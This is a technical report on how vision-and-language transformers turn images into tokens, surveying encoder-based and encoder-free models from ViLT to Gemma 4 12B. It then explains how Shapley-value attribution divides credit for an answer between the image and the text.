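# Vision-and-language transformers without a visual encoder, and how to tell which input drove their output

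## How images and words enter one transformer

A vision-and-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces an output that depends on both, such as a caption or the answer to a question. In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides modern models into a visual encoder that turns pixels into a list of vectors, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors. A visual encoder is any deep network that processes the image before it is combined with the text. Some models, called encoder-free, have no such network. They cut the image into small squares and feed these, almost unprocessed, into the same layers that process the words. Models that do have a visual encoder are called encoder-based.

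Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a red cup on a table and asked "What colour is the cup?" If it answers "red", the answer may have come from the cup's pixels, from a red napkin beside the cup, or from the wording of the question and a tendency to answer "red". Attribution is the attempt to find out which, by assigning credit for the output to parts of the input. What counts as a part depends on how the image entered the model.

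### Tokens, layers and masks

Nearly all of these models use the transformer, an architecture that works on a sequence of vectors. For text, a tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table gives each token its embedding, a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the smaller models below). The model adds a second vector to the embedding to encode the token's position, because the next operation ignores order.

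That operation is self-attention. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Pixel-BERT*, write it for a matrix X that holds the vectors of all the tokens. Three learned weight matrices turn X into queries Q, keys K and values V, and then

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad X_{att} = AV,$$

where d is the length of the vectors. Each row of A belongs to one token and holds positive weights that sum to one. The weights fix how much of every token's value goes into the new vector for that one token. If the row for "cup" puts a large weight on a vector that came from the image, information from that part of the image flows into the vector for "cup". A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The two steps together make a layer, and a transformer stacks a dozen or more of them. After a single layer the vector at the position of "cup" already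 holds a mixture, which is a large part of why attribution is hard.

An attention mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. With bidirectional masking, every token can attend to all the others, both before and after it. BERT, the language model that early vision-and-language transformers copied, works this way and is trained to predict hidden words from the rest of the text. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) extended this training to images by hiding each word with a probability of 0.15 and letting the model use the picture as well. In one of its captions, the hidden word is "carrot", which is obvious from the picture but not from the rest of the caption.

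Under causal masking, a token can attend only to itself and what comes before it. Large language models use causal masking because they write from left to right, one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the tokens so far. Vo explains that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities given to each of its tokens. When an image comes before the text, each of these probabilities also depends on the image's vectors.

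If the image comes before the question in the sequence and the mask is strictly causal, the question cannot affect the vectors at the image positions in any layer, because no information can flow back from the word "cup" to the image. The model can therefore pick out the image content relevant to the question only at the question and answer positions. In a bidirectional model, the question changes the image vectors too.

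### Four ways to turn an image into tokens

Images have no fixed vocabulary and no obvious unit like a word, so a model's designers must decide what counts as one token. This report calls each image vector in the transformer's sequence a visual token.

For several years, the usual choice was to represent an image by the objects in it. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector called Faster R-CNN on Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 images in which people had marked objects and their attributes. The detector works in two stages. First, a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture, computes a map of features, and a small network uses that map to propose boxes that might contain objects. The program discards boxes that overlap heavily with a better-scoring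 one. In the second stage, it crops the feature map to each remaining box and predicts an object class and a tighter box. Anderson and colleagues used 1,600 object classes and 400 attribute classes, so the label for a box around a cup might be "red cup". The region feature is the average of the features inside the box, a vector of 2,048 numbers.

The detector kept every box with a class probability above 0.2, up to a maximum of 100, though keeping only the top 36 worked almost as well. The next model received the vectors for these boxes without the predicted labels, but the vectors can still encode what the labels express. Because the detector was trained to predict attributes, the region feature may well encode the colour of the cup before the model receives any of the question.

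On the validation questions of VQA v2.0, a standard set of questions about photographs, Anderson and colleagues scored 63.2% with features from boxed regions and 59.4% with the best uniform grid. Some of that gap may come from training data rather than the boxes themselves, because the grid network was trained only on ImageNet, an image-classification set, and not on Visual Genome's object and attribute annotations.

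Huang and colleagues objected that an object detector discards much of what a question can be about. It recognizes only a fixed set of categories, and its rectangular boxes include background and lose an object's shape. Their example is the question "Is the girl touching the ground?" A detector can find the girl and the ground, but the two boxes overlap whether or not she is in the air. Their model, Pixel-BERT, returned to an older method, grid features. A convolutional network shrinks the image 64-fold along each side, and each cell of the resulting map becomes one visual token. Each cell corresponds to a square of 64 by 64 pixels, although its value depends on a wider area. The convolutional network is trained together with the transformer, whereas the detector in earlier models usually stayed frozen. With a large convolutional network, Pixel-BERT reached 74.45% on one of the VQA v2.0 test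 splits, against 72.42% for LXMERT, which used boxes. With a smaller one it reached 71.35%, so much of the improvement comes from the size of the encoder.

The design that most current models follow puts a pretrained vision transformer in front of a large language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* introduced its best-known example, LLaVA, and *ViPER* (2025) describes later open models as largely extensions of it. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sets out the steps:

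1. The program crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches, a grid of 24 by 24. A patch is a small square of pixels on a fixed grid, cut with no regard to objects.
2. The image half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions, embeds the patches and runs them through its own layers of self-attention.
3. A connector (also called an adapter or projector) maps each output vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings.
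4. The 576 results go in front of the embedded question, and the language model generates its answer from the whole sequence.

The connector can be as simple as a single trainable matrix, as in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). That paper also lists more elaborate options, such as the Q-Former in the BLIP-2 model, which condenses the encoder's output into a short list of vectors that no longer correspond to places in the picture. According to *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026), training generally adjusts the connector and the language model but leaves the encoder unchanged.

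Researchers can also replace the encoder when it is a separate part, which isn't possible in an encoder-free model. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) swaps one vision network for another while keeping the connector design and the language model the same, so a change in behaviour probably comes from the encoder.

The encoder's output at position 200 no longer represents patch 200 alone, because self-attention has repeatedly mixed information among the patches. Vo describes the results as contextualised tokens that capture "both local details and global structure". A token from a bare stretch of wall may therefore hold information about the cup.

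The last option is to leave out the visual encoder. *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) flattens each patch of 32 by 32 pixels into a list of numbers, multiplies it by one matrix, adds a position vector and passes the result to the transformer alongside the words. *ELF* (2026), a paper on models that read heart recordings, lists Fuyu-8B (2023) among the first models to do the same with a causal language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares how much training models need with and without an encoder. LLaVA's encoder also begins by cutting the image into patches and multiplying them by a matrix, but in an encoder-free model the patches first interact with one another in the same layers where they interact with the question.

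### One stream or two

A designer has to choose the first layer in which visual tokens and text tokens can influence each other. This layer is the fusion boundary.

Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2019), in *VisualBERT*, concatenate the word embeddings and image-region features into one sequence before the first layer. They run this sequence through an ordinary BERT with 12 layers, each with 12 parallel attention operations, or heads. Only an extra vector added to each token distinguishes text from image. This is a single-stream model, so each row of the attention matrix divides its weight among both words and image regions.

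LXMERT is a dual-stream model. Nine layers process the words alone and five layers process the boxes alone. Five further layers then join them by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one side and the keys and values from the other:

$$\hat h_i = \mathrm{CrossAtt}(h_i, \{v_1,\dots,v_m\}), \qquad \hat v_j = \mathrm{CrossAtt}(v_j, \{h_1,\dots,h_n\}).$$

The h are word vectors and the v are box vectors. After each exchange between them, self-attention runs again within each set. The vector for the word "cup" goes through nine text layers before it first receives information from the image. The weights in a cross-attention row sum to one over the boxes alone, so they can be used to rank the boxes but not to measure how much the boxes mattered relative to the words.

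To test whether combining image and text early helps, Li and colleagues built a version of VisualBERT that kept them separate until a new final layer. On VQA v2.0, this version scored 68.18% and the full model scored 70.80%. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, the scores were 64.6% and 67.4%. The two versions did equally well at matching phrases to boxes in an image. Early fusion therefore seems to help when the model has to combine several facts, and to matter less when it only has to locate something. Using two streams also takes more parameters. *Are we pretraining it right?* (2020) lists 110 million for VisualBERT and 250 million for ViLBERT, a dual-stream model.

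How many streams a model has and how much processing the image gets beforehand are separate choices, so "single-stream" does not mean "encoder-free". VisualBERT has one stream but runs the image through a full object detector first. LLaVA also processes image and text in one stack of layers, after CLIP has encoded the image.

### What attribution can give credit to

An attribution method starts from one number the model produced. In VisualBERT that number can be the score for "red" in a list of 3,129 frequent answers. In LLaVA it is the probability that the next token is "red". The method then returns a score for how much each part of the input contributed to that number, and people usually draw the image scores as a heat map over the photograph. The definition of contribution varies widely between methods. Some use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a small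 change in the input, and others remove part of the input and measure how the output changes.

Attribution is narrower than interpretability. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, following earlier work, defines interpretability as extracting the knowledge and mechanisms a model has learned in order to explain how and why it produces its outputs. The survey also identifies a difficulty specific to models that process images, which is expressing visual embeddings in terms a person can understand. Readers can tell what a high score for the text token "colour" refers to, but a visual token has no name unless the interface supplies one, and the four interfaces differ in this respect.

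| Interface | Example | Visual tokens per image | What has processed the image before the shared layers | Unit that receives credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region features | VisualBERT, LXMERT | 36 to 100 across models | An object detector | A box with a predicted label |
| Grid features | Pixel-BERT | Up to 146 or 260 | A convolutional network | A cell of a fixed grid |
| Encoder and connector | LLaVA | 576 | A vision transformer | An encoded token |
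| Raw patches | ViLT | Up to 240 | One linear projection | A square of pixels |

The counts for boxes, grid cells and raw patches come from Kim and colleagues. Visual tokens now make up most of the sequence in many models. *AdaptVision* (2025) notes that they can outnumber the question's tokens 20 to 1, so a heat map for the cup may have hundreds of image cells to compare with only half a dozen words.

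With boxes, the result is easy to read but a little too simple. For example, the box "cup" might receive most of the credit and the box "table" some. But the table's box also contains the cup, so credit for "table" may be credit for red pixels inside the cup. Each label is the detector's guess, and the later layers never received it as a word. If the detector missed the cup, there is no "cup" box to credit.

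A grid cell has no label, and the grid sets its edges regardless of what the image shows, so a cup may fill one cell and half of the next. Encoded tokens can also be shown as cells on a heat map, but the encoder has already moved information between positions. A high score at the edge of a table therefore means that the vector at that position mattered, but doesn't identify which pixels made it matter.

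Of the four units, only a raw patch still represents just its own pixels when it enters the shared layers. It is also the hardest to interpret. One patch might contain part of a cup's handle, some tablecloth and a strip of shadow. Nothing in the model's input marks the six or eight patches that make up the cup, so whoever reads the heat map has to identify them.

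## Models that read raw patches, from ViLT to Gemma 4 12B

Speed was the first reason to drop the visual encoder. In the vision-and-language models of 2019 and 2020, most of the computation went into extracting image features with a detector before the transformer ran. The delay tended not to show up in experiments, because researchers ran the detector over their training images once and stored the results, but a user with a new photograph had to wait for the detector to run. Kim and colleagues built ViLT (Vision-and-Language Transformer) to work without one.

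Kim and colleagues also had evidence that strong encoders are not enough. CLIP only compares the final vectors of its two networks. They trained a small classifier on the combined vectors for NLVR2, the test with pairs of photographs, and it scored 50.99%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. ViLT therefore does nearly all of its computation in the layers where image and text interact.

### ViLT from pixels to answer

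Take the photograph of the red cup and the question about its colour. ViLT gets from these to an answer in seven steps:

1. The program resizes the photograph so that its shorter side is 384 pixels and its longer side at most 640, then cuts it into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The largest possible image gives 12 × 20 = 240 patches.
2. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a flattened patch is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ViLT multiplies this list by a learned matrix and gets 768 numbers, the length of its word embeddings. The matrix has 3,072 × 768 entries, or about 2.4 million parameters.
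3. ViLT adds a position vector to each patch and each word. It stretches or shrinks its table of patch positions to fit the shape of the photograph.
4. It adds one of two modality-type vectors, which mark a token as text or as image.
5. It joins the two lists into one sequence, with the words first.
6. Twelve transformer layers process the sequence. Every token can attend to every other.
7. A last matrix and a squashing function turn the vector at the first position into a summary of the whole input, and a small classifier picks an answer from it.

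In symbols, with the word pieces t, the flattened patches v, the word-embedding matrix T and the patch matrix V:

$$\bar t = [t_{\text{class}};\, t_1T;\dots;t_LT]+T^{\text{pos}}, \qquad \bar v=[v_{\text{class}};\, v_1V;\dots;v_NV]+V^{\text{pos}},$$

$$z^0=[\,\bar t+t^{\text{type}};\ \bar v+v^{\text{type}}\,].$$

The two "class" entries are extra learned tokens that stand in front of the words and in front of the patches. Layer d then computes

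$$\hat z^{d}=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z^{d-1}))+z^{d-1}, \qquad z^{d}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat z^{d}))+\hat z^{d},$$

and the summary is

$$p=\tanh(z^{12}_0\,W_{\text{pool}}).$$

MSA is self-attention with 12 heads, MLP is the feed-forward network, and LN rescales each vector to a standard size. The terms after the plus signs mean that each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it.

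The first position in the sequence holds the text's class token, which starts with no image information. Everything the classifier receives about the cup therefore reached that position through attention.

The projection matrix can only compute weighted sums of the pixel values within each patch. It can pass on a patch's average redness, but whether the red belongs to a cup or a napkin depends on the neighbouring patches, so the shared layers have to determine that. The projection also outputs one number for every four it receives, so it can't preserve every possible patch exactly. The practical loss is probably much smaller than that ratio suggests, because neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other.

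### What ViLT trained on, and what it started from

ViLT learned from about four million images with nearly ten million captions. The training had two main objectives.

The first objective is image-text matching. Half of the time, the program replaces the image with a random one, and ViLT has to predict from the summary vector p whether the image and caption belong together. Neither input alone reveals the answer, so this objective rewards using both. Kim and colleagues added a smaller term that rewards alignment between word vectors and patch vectors, which also lets them draw heat maps from words to patches.

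The second is masked language modelling, also used by LXMERT, in which the model predicts hidden words. It can sometimes do this from the text alone. The tokenizer splits "giraffe" into "gi", "raf" and "fe", and a model that sees the first and last pieces can fill in the middle one without using the image. Kim and colleagues therefore hid whole words, each with a probability of 0.15. The change raised the score on VQA v2.0 only from 70.16% to 70.33%, and on NLVR2 from 74.15% to 74.57%.

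Kim and colleagues also masked image patches, with a probability of 0.15, and trained ViLT to predict the average colour of each one. This did not help. Scores fell from 70.33% to 70.21% on VQA v2.0 and from 74.57% to 73.54% on NLVR2. A similar objective had been an important source of gains in models with region features, but there the target came from an object detector, and predicting a label such as "cup" is more demanding than predicting an average colour. Kim and colleagues speculated that the region version helps by preserving image information up to the last layer. If they are right, ViLT has no comparable training objective to keep a patch's content at that patch's position, so a heat map taken from its upper layers is harder to trust.

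Earlier models often started with weights from BERT, which had processed only text. This worked because a detector had already analysed the image. ViLT has no separate visual encoder, so its shared layers must process the image themselves. Kim and colleagues therefore started these layers with weights from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They also tried combining BERT's layers with the vision transformer's patch projection, but report in a footnote, without numbers, that this did not work. ViLT learned its word embeddings from scratch.

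So the first encoder-free model in this line began as an image encoder and was later trained to handle words. "Encoder-free" means that no separate visual encoder runs when someone asks a question, but the model's weights may still come from one.

### The results of 2021

Kim and colleagues timed the models on one graphics card of the period. The scores are percentages, and ViLT's come from its best version, which was trained for longer and on randomly altered images.

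| Model | Image input | Time per input | VQA v2.0 | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER-Base | Region features | about 900 ms | 72.70 | 75.80 |
| VinVL-Base | Region features | about 650 ms | 75.95 | 83.08 |
| Pixel-BERT, large network | Grid features | about 160 ms | 74.45 | 77.20 |
| Pixel-BERT, small network | Grid features | about 60 ms | 71.35 | 72.40 |
| ViLT | Raw patches | about 15 ms | 71.26 | 76.13 |

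ViLT is sixty times faster than UNITER, but much of the difference comes from how UNITER filters object boxes rather than from its visual encoder. UNITER spends more than 500 of its 900 milliseconds discarding overlapping boxes separately for each of 1,600 object classes, a step with no learned parameters. Compared with Pixel-BERT, which doesn't use boxes, ViLT is four to eleven times faster.

On NLVR2, ViLT slightly beat UNITER. On VQA v2.0, it lost to UNITER by about a point and a half, and to VinVL, which had extra training data, by nearly five points. Kim and colleagues suspected that a detector's separate object representations make question answering easier to learn, because the questions usually ask about objects. ViLT has to combine half a dozen patches to represent the cup, which a detector provides as one item.

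They did not test this guess, and the table contains some evidence against it. The large Pixel-BERT also has no boxes, yet it beats UNITER by nearly two points, while the small one is level with ViLT. The power of the visual network may therefore explain as much of the difference in scores as the boxes do. The region-based models also received larger images, up to 800 by 1,333 pixels, with about four times as many pixels as ViLT's.

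### Fuyu-8B and EVE

ViLT, like VisualBERT, chooses from a fixed list of answers, while its successors generate their answers as text because they feed the patches into a causal language model with billions of parameters. Adept's Fuyu-8B kept the single projection and could take images of any shape. In *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models*, Diao, Cui and colleagues (2024) rated its benchmark results as average and complained that Adept had not disclosed the model's training procedure or data.

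EVE was meant to be a recipe that others could repeat. It starts from Vicuna-7B, a text-only language model, whereas ViLT started from an image model. Before EVE trains on any images, its shared layers have already learned a lot about which answers are likely to follow which questions, but nothing about pixels.

EVE embeds patches in several steps instead of with a single matrix. A convolution with a stride of 14 pixels produces a grid of cells, and averaging merges each 2 by 2 block, so one visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Each token then draws on its own four cells through cross-attention, which can restore detail blurred by the averaging. A marker ends each row of visual tokens because the language model otherwise has no indication of where a new row begins. With the longest side at 672 pixels, a square image gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens.

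EVE also puts a special token in front of the patches, and this token attends to all of them before the shared layers begin. Credit assigned to it applies to the whole image rather than a particular location, so a heat map over the patches can't show it.

Diao and colleagues found that training collapsed easily if they trained the whole model from the start, so they first froze Vicuna and trained only the new visual parts on 16 million captioned images. They then trained the whole model on 33 million, and finally on conversations about images. The model's language ability dropped noticeably in the second stage, and they tried to limit the loss by lowering the learning rate.

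The finished EVE model has no visual encoder, but what it learned about images came partly from models that have one. During training, an extra module compared EVE's internal patch vectors with CLIP's output for the same places in the image and penalised the squared difference. The developers removed this module afterwards. The captions came from Emu2 and LLaVA-1.5, which both have their own visual encoders.

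In a later comparison by the same group, the high-resolution EVE roughly matched LLaVA-1.5 on the image part of SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test (64.6 to 64.3), but scored well below it on MMBench, another multiple-choice test (52.3 to 64.3). EVE also used up to 2,304 visual tokens per image, compared with 576 for LLaVA-1.5, so the similar SEED-Bench scores overstate how close the two models were.

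### Separate weights for the image

Loss of language ability became the main problem for models that start from a language model. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mono-InternVL*, attributed this to shared weights. If the same weights process both words and patches, training on patches overwrites what the model learned from text.

Their remedy leaves attention shared and gives each kind of token its own feed-forward network:

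$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{FFN}_v(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a visual token,}\\ \mathrm{FFN}_t(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a text token.}\end{cases}$$

The visual network starts as a copy of the textual one. For the first 1.2 billion image-text pairs, Luo and colleagues froze the entire original language model and trained only the patch embedding and the visual networks. They then unfroze attention for another 143 million pairs, and unfroze everything else in the last stage.

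InternVL-1.5-2B is an unusually good comparison for Mono-InternVL because it uses the same language model and high-quality data but has a visual encoder. Mono-InternVL averaged 55.2 on a set of general benchmarks, against 54.4 for InternVL-1.5-2B, but scored lower on question-answering benchmarks, averaging 70.1 against 71.7. It produced its first word up to 67% sooner. Mono-InternVL needed more than a billion image-text pairs to reach these scores, while CLIP's training set had 400 million.

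Mono-InternVL receives a thumbnail of the entire picture as well as the patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so the cup appears in its input twice. If someone blacks out the cup's patches but leaves the thumbnail unchanged, the model can still answer "red".

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVEv2*, measured how much a language model's weights change when it learns to process images. A model without a visual encoder needed extensive changes, most of all in its normalization layers, while a model with an encoder needed only small ones. The team took this as a sign that giving images and text separate feed-forward networks does not separate their processing enough.

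In EVEv2 every weight inside the layers exists twice. Token i has a type u, either visual or textual, and the type selects the matrices:

$$Q_i=x_iW_Q^{u_i}, \qquad K_i=x_iW_K^{u_i}, \qquad V_i=x_iW_V^{u_i}.$$

The normalization and feed-forward weights follow the same rule. All tokens still share one attention operation, so a word can attend to a patch in the first layer. The model stores two sets of weights, but each token passes through only one, so the amount of computation is the same as in an ordinary transformer.

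Diao and colleagues compared this design with a version that separates only the feed-forward networks, as Mono-InternVL does. Full separation was ahead by an average of 0.8 points after 8 million training examples and 1.4 points after 24 million. When they separated only the normalization layers, the average was 48.8%, against 51.6% for the full design. The gaps are modest and the training runs fairly short, but all three comparisons favor full separation. In line with these results, Mono-InternVL's successor, *Mono-InternVL-1.5* (2025), adds separate attention weights for visual tokens, and it uses about 58% less pre-training data.

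EVEv2 also dropped CLIP as a teacher because detailed captions served the same purpose. A program based on LLaVA-1.6 generated those captions, so its training still indirectly involved a model with a visual encoder.

NEO, a third model from an overlapping group of researchers, goes back to shared weights. In *From Pixels to Words*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to protect the language model by putting new layers in front of it. They call these layers the pre-Buffer; the smaller NEO has 12 and the larger has six. In the first training phase, they trained the pre-Buffer and the patch embedding from scratch and kept most of the language model frozen. They then merged the pre-Buffer and the language model and trained them as one stack.

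NEO's pre-Buffer sits where a visual encoder would and is roughly the size of existing encoders. But it also processes words, which makes it part of the shared transformer. NEO is therefore encoder-free, although it is a borderline case.

NEO also follows encoders in letting every patch attend to every other patch in the same image, including later ones. Diao and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier models, including SAIL (2025). In a strictly causal model, a patch in the top left corner cannot attend to the rest of the picture. Words in NEO remain under the causal mask.

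### Image tokens from a fixed vocabulary

All of these models work with continuous vectors, so a slightly redder patch gives a slightly different token. Chameleon (2024) instead converts an image into entries from a fixed list, much as a tokenizer does with text.

The conversion uses a network that researchers train beforehand, called a vector-quantizing tokenizer. It computes a vector e for each small area of the picture and replaces it with the nearest vector in a learned codebook:

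$$k=\arg\min_j \lVert e-c_j\rVert.$$

The transformer receives only the number k and looks up its embedding, as it would for a word. A second network can turn a grid of these numbers back into pixels, so the same transformer can also produce images, one number at a time.

It is doubtful that Chameleon is encoder-free, although several papers, including *EVEv2*, list it that way. Its tokenizer is a deep network that processes the image before the text comes in, so it is a visual encoder, though an unusual one because it outputs discrete tokens. These tokens don't preserve the exact pixel values. Two slightly different reds may receive the same token number, which erases the difference between them. Discrete tokens also make it hard to pass gradients back to the pixels, because a tiny change to a pixel either leaves the token number unchanged or makes it jump.

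Diao and colleagues compared the approaches by connecting the same language model, Vicuna-7B, to CLIP, a discrete tokenizer, or a patch embedding with no pretraining. CLIP led at first. The patch embedding closed much of the gap as the training data grew, but the discrete tokenizer stayed behind. They attribute its lag to the information lost in rounding and to its training, which taught it to reconstruct images rather than recognise what is in them.

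That was only one tokenizer, and discrete tokens can work. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, *EVEv2* lists two models that use discrete tokens, Chameleon at 4.8 and Emu3 at 64.7. The patch-based EVE scored 56.8. However, Emu3 can use about 16,000 tokens per image, while Chameleon uses 1,024.

### Gemma 4 12B

Until 2026, the encoder-free models were mostly research projects with limited data. Google's Gemma 4 12B belongs to a family of five openly available models, and the other four have visual encoders. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* gives speed and memory as the reasons for omitting the encoder, since separate encoders delay the first word of an answer and the developers wanted a model that runs on a laptop.

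The image path is almost as simple as ViLT's. A patch measures 48 by 48 pixels, so it holds 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers, and one matrix maps these to the 3,840 dimensions of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) puts the whole embedding module at 35 million parameters, in place of an encoder with 550 million. Grootendorst, in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*, explains what they are for, and the sum works out:

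- The projection matrix has 6,912 × 3,840 entries, about 26.5 million.
- Two tables hold position vectors, one for the column of a patch and one for its row. Each has 1,120 × 3,840 entries, about 4.3 million.

For the patch in column 2 and row 1, the model takes one vector from each table and adds both to the projected patch. The module has no attention, so it processes each patch separately.

The 48-pixel patch size comes from the other Gemma 4 models, which cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, run them through a vision transformer and then average each 3-by-3 block of outputs. One visual token therefore covers 48 by 48 pixels in all five models, and each model can use up to 1,120 tokens per image. Someone comparing heat maps from Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B can use the same grid for both, but in the 31B model the vision transformer has already mixed information from the whole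 image into each token.

Google DeepMind says it trained Gemma 4 12B "from scratch", whereas EVE, Mono-InternVL, EVEv2 and NEO started from trained language models and ViLT started from a trained image classifier. The pre-training data for Gemma 4 12B combined web documents, code, images and audio. The technical report does not give a schedule, so it is unclear whether training included images from the start.

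The report also omits the number of layers, which is 48 according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). In five out of six layers, attention is local, so a token can attend only to a limited stretch of tokens before it. The other eight layers have unrestricted attention. A word immediately after an image can attend to the nearest patches in the first layer, but it can't attend directly to patches outside the local window until the first unrestricted layer.

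On most visual benchmarks, the 12B model scores between the smaller and larger members of its family, as its size would suggest. The exception is when the image gets 280 tokens instead of 1,120. The program then shrinks the image to half its width and height, which makes small print harder to read. InfographicVQA consists of questions about information graphics. OmniDocBench measures errors in reading documents, so lower scores are better.

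| Gemma 4 model | Visual encoder | InfographicVQA: 1,120 tokens | 280 tokens | OmniDocBench: 1,120 tokens | 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 550M parameters | 92.0 | 82.8 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| 26B-A4B | 550M parameters | 89.3 | 77.8 | 0.149 | 0.269 |
| 12B | None | 88.4 | 58.7 | 0.164 | 0.408 |
| E4B | 150M parameters | 70.0 | 54.8 | 0.181 | 0.307 |

At full resolution, the 12B model scores within a point of the 26B model on InfographicVQA. At low resolution, the 12B model's score falls by 30 points and the 26B model's by fewer than 12. The 12B model even drops below the much smaller E4B on documents, but it loses only 1.4 points on MMMU Pro, a test of college-level problems with pictures.

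Google DeepMind offer no explanation. A plausible one is that the encoders process small print in 16-pixel squares, through many layers, before averaging anything. In the 12B model, a single matrix compresses a square nine times as large into one vector, and that square may contain several tiny words. The models also differ in size and training, so the table can't prove this. Whatever the cause, a patch that holds several words also limits attribution, because a heat map can't divide the credit among them.

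### Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small (2026) is the other large encoder-free model with open weights. According to Harwath and colleagues, it has 42 layers and cuts the image into patches of 40 by 40 pixels. A small four-layer network turns the 4,800 numbers in each patch into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

Four layers can respond to combinations of pixels, such as a sharp edge between red and white, while a single matrix can only add pixels up with fixed weights. The four layers still process each patch separately, as in ViLT and Gemma 4 12B.

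Inkling-Small also has many feed-forward networks, called experts, in its layers and uses only a few of them for each token, so about 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters are active at a time. Mono-InternVL uses a fixed rule to assign the image its own feed-forward network, whereas a model like Inkling-Small learns which experts to use, so image and text could end up in different experts without anyone planning it, or could share them.

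### How much the image and the text share

"Encoder-free" thus covers models with quite different insides.

| Model | Before the shared layers | Pixels per visual token | Weights that image and text share | Origin of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | One matrix | 32 × 32 | All | Image classifier |
| EVE | Convolution, averaging, cross-attention | 28 × 28 | All | Language model, with CLIP as teacher |
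| Mono-InternVL | Patch embedding and small network | 28 × 28 | Attention | Language model |
| EVEv2 | Two convolutions | 32 × 32 | None | Language model |
| NEO | Two convolutions | 32 × 32 | All | New layers, then a language model |
| Gemma 4 12B | One matrix | 48 × 48 | All | Trained from scratch |
| Inkling-Small | Four-layer network | 40 × 40 | Attention; learned choice of experts | Training on text, audio, images and video |

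EVEv2 is the extreme case, because its visual weights form a complete second network that runs beside the language model and exchanges information with it in every layer. It still counts as encoder-free because the image and text can interact from the first layer on, though one could fairly call the second network a visual encoder spread over the whole depth of the model. The separation lets researchers alter the weights for images without changing those for text. In ViLT or Gemma 4 12B, any change to a feed-forward network affects how the model processes both images and text.

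The order of the input also matters under a causal mask. Harwath and colleagues describe Gemma 4 12B's standard layout as putting text before images, so the question about the cup can affect how the model processes the cup's patches from the first layer on. However, they found that the early layers of both Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small process images almost independently of the text.

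## What it means to credit an output to the image or the text

Suppose a model answers "red" to the question about the cup. To measure how much of that answer is due to the photograph, we first need to define "how much". The definition usually comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a shared payoff among several players. Here the players are the image and the text, and the payoff is the score the model gives its answer.

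### One answer, four scores

With two players, four runs of the model are enough. The numbers below are invented.

| Input | Score for "red" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Question only | 0.6 |
| Photograph only | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The 0.6 is the model's language prior, or what it can answer from the text alone. Perhaps most of the cups in its training captions were red. The photograph alone scores 0 because, without the question, "red" is no more of an answer than "table" or "kitchen".

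The image's credit depends on whether it is added before or after the question. If it is added first, to an empty input, the score stays at 0, so its credit is 0. If it is added after the question, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so its credit is 0.3. The score also drops by 0.3 if the image is removed from the complete input.

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the players could arrive. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula for player j among n players:

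$$\varphi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

N is the set of all players, S runs over the groups that leave out j, and v(S) is the score with only the players in S present. The fraction is the probability that the players in S, and no others, come before j in a random order. With two players there are two orders, so the image gets (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15 and the text gets (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. These add up to 0.9, the score with both present.

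The same four scores also yield an interaction term. For an image I and a text T, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, start with two main effects, or what each input does alone:

$$\Phi_I=v(I)-v(\emptyset),\qquad \Phi_T=v(T)-v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction is whatever the main effects leave unexplained. It equals the extra amount that the image adds when the text is already there:

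$$\Phi_{IT}=\bigl[v(I,T)-v(T)\bigr]-\bigl[v(I)-v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

For the cup, the main effect is 0 for the image and 0.6 for the text, and the interaction is 0.3. The Shapley value gives each input its main effect plus half the interaction, so the image gets 0.15.

### Why no rule settles the split

The interaction of 0.3 appears only when the photograph and the question are both present. The four scores don't determine how to divide it between the two inputs, so any division requires a separate rule.

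Shapley's rule has a strong mathematical justification, because it is the only rule with all four of the properties listed in *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022). The credits add up to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, a player with no effect gets nothing, and the credits from two games can be added together. But people chose these properties because they seemed fair, and the 0.3 is divided in half because the rule requires equal treatment. The even split doesn't show that the photograph did half of the joint work inside the model.

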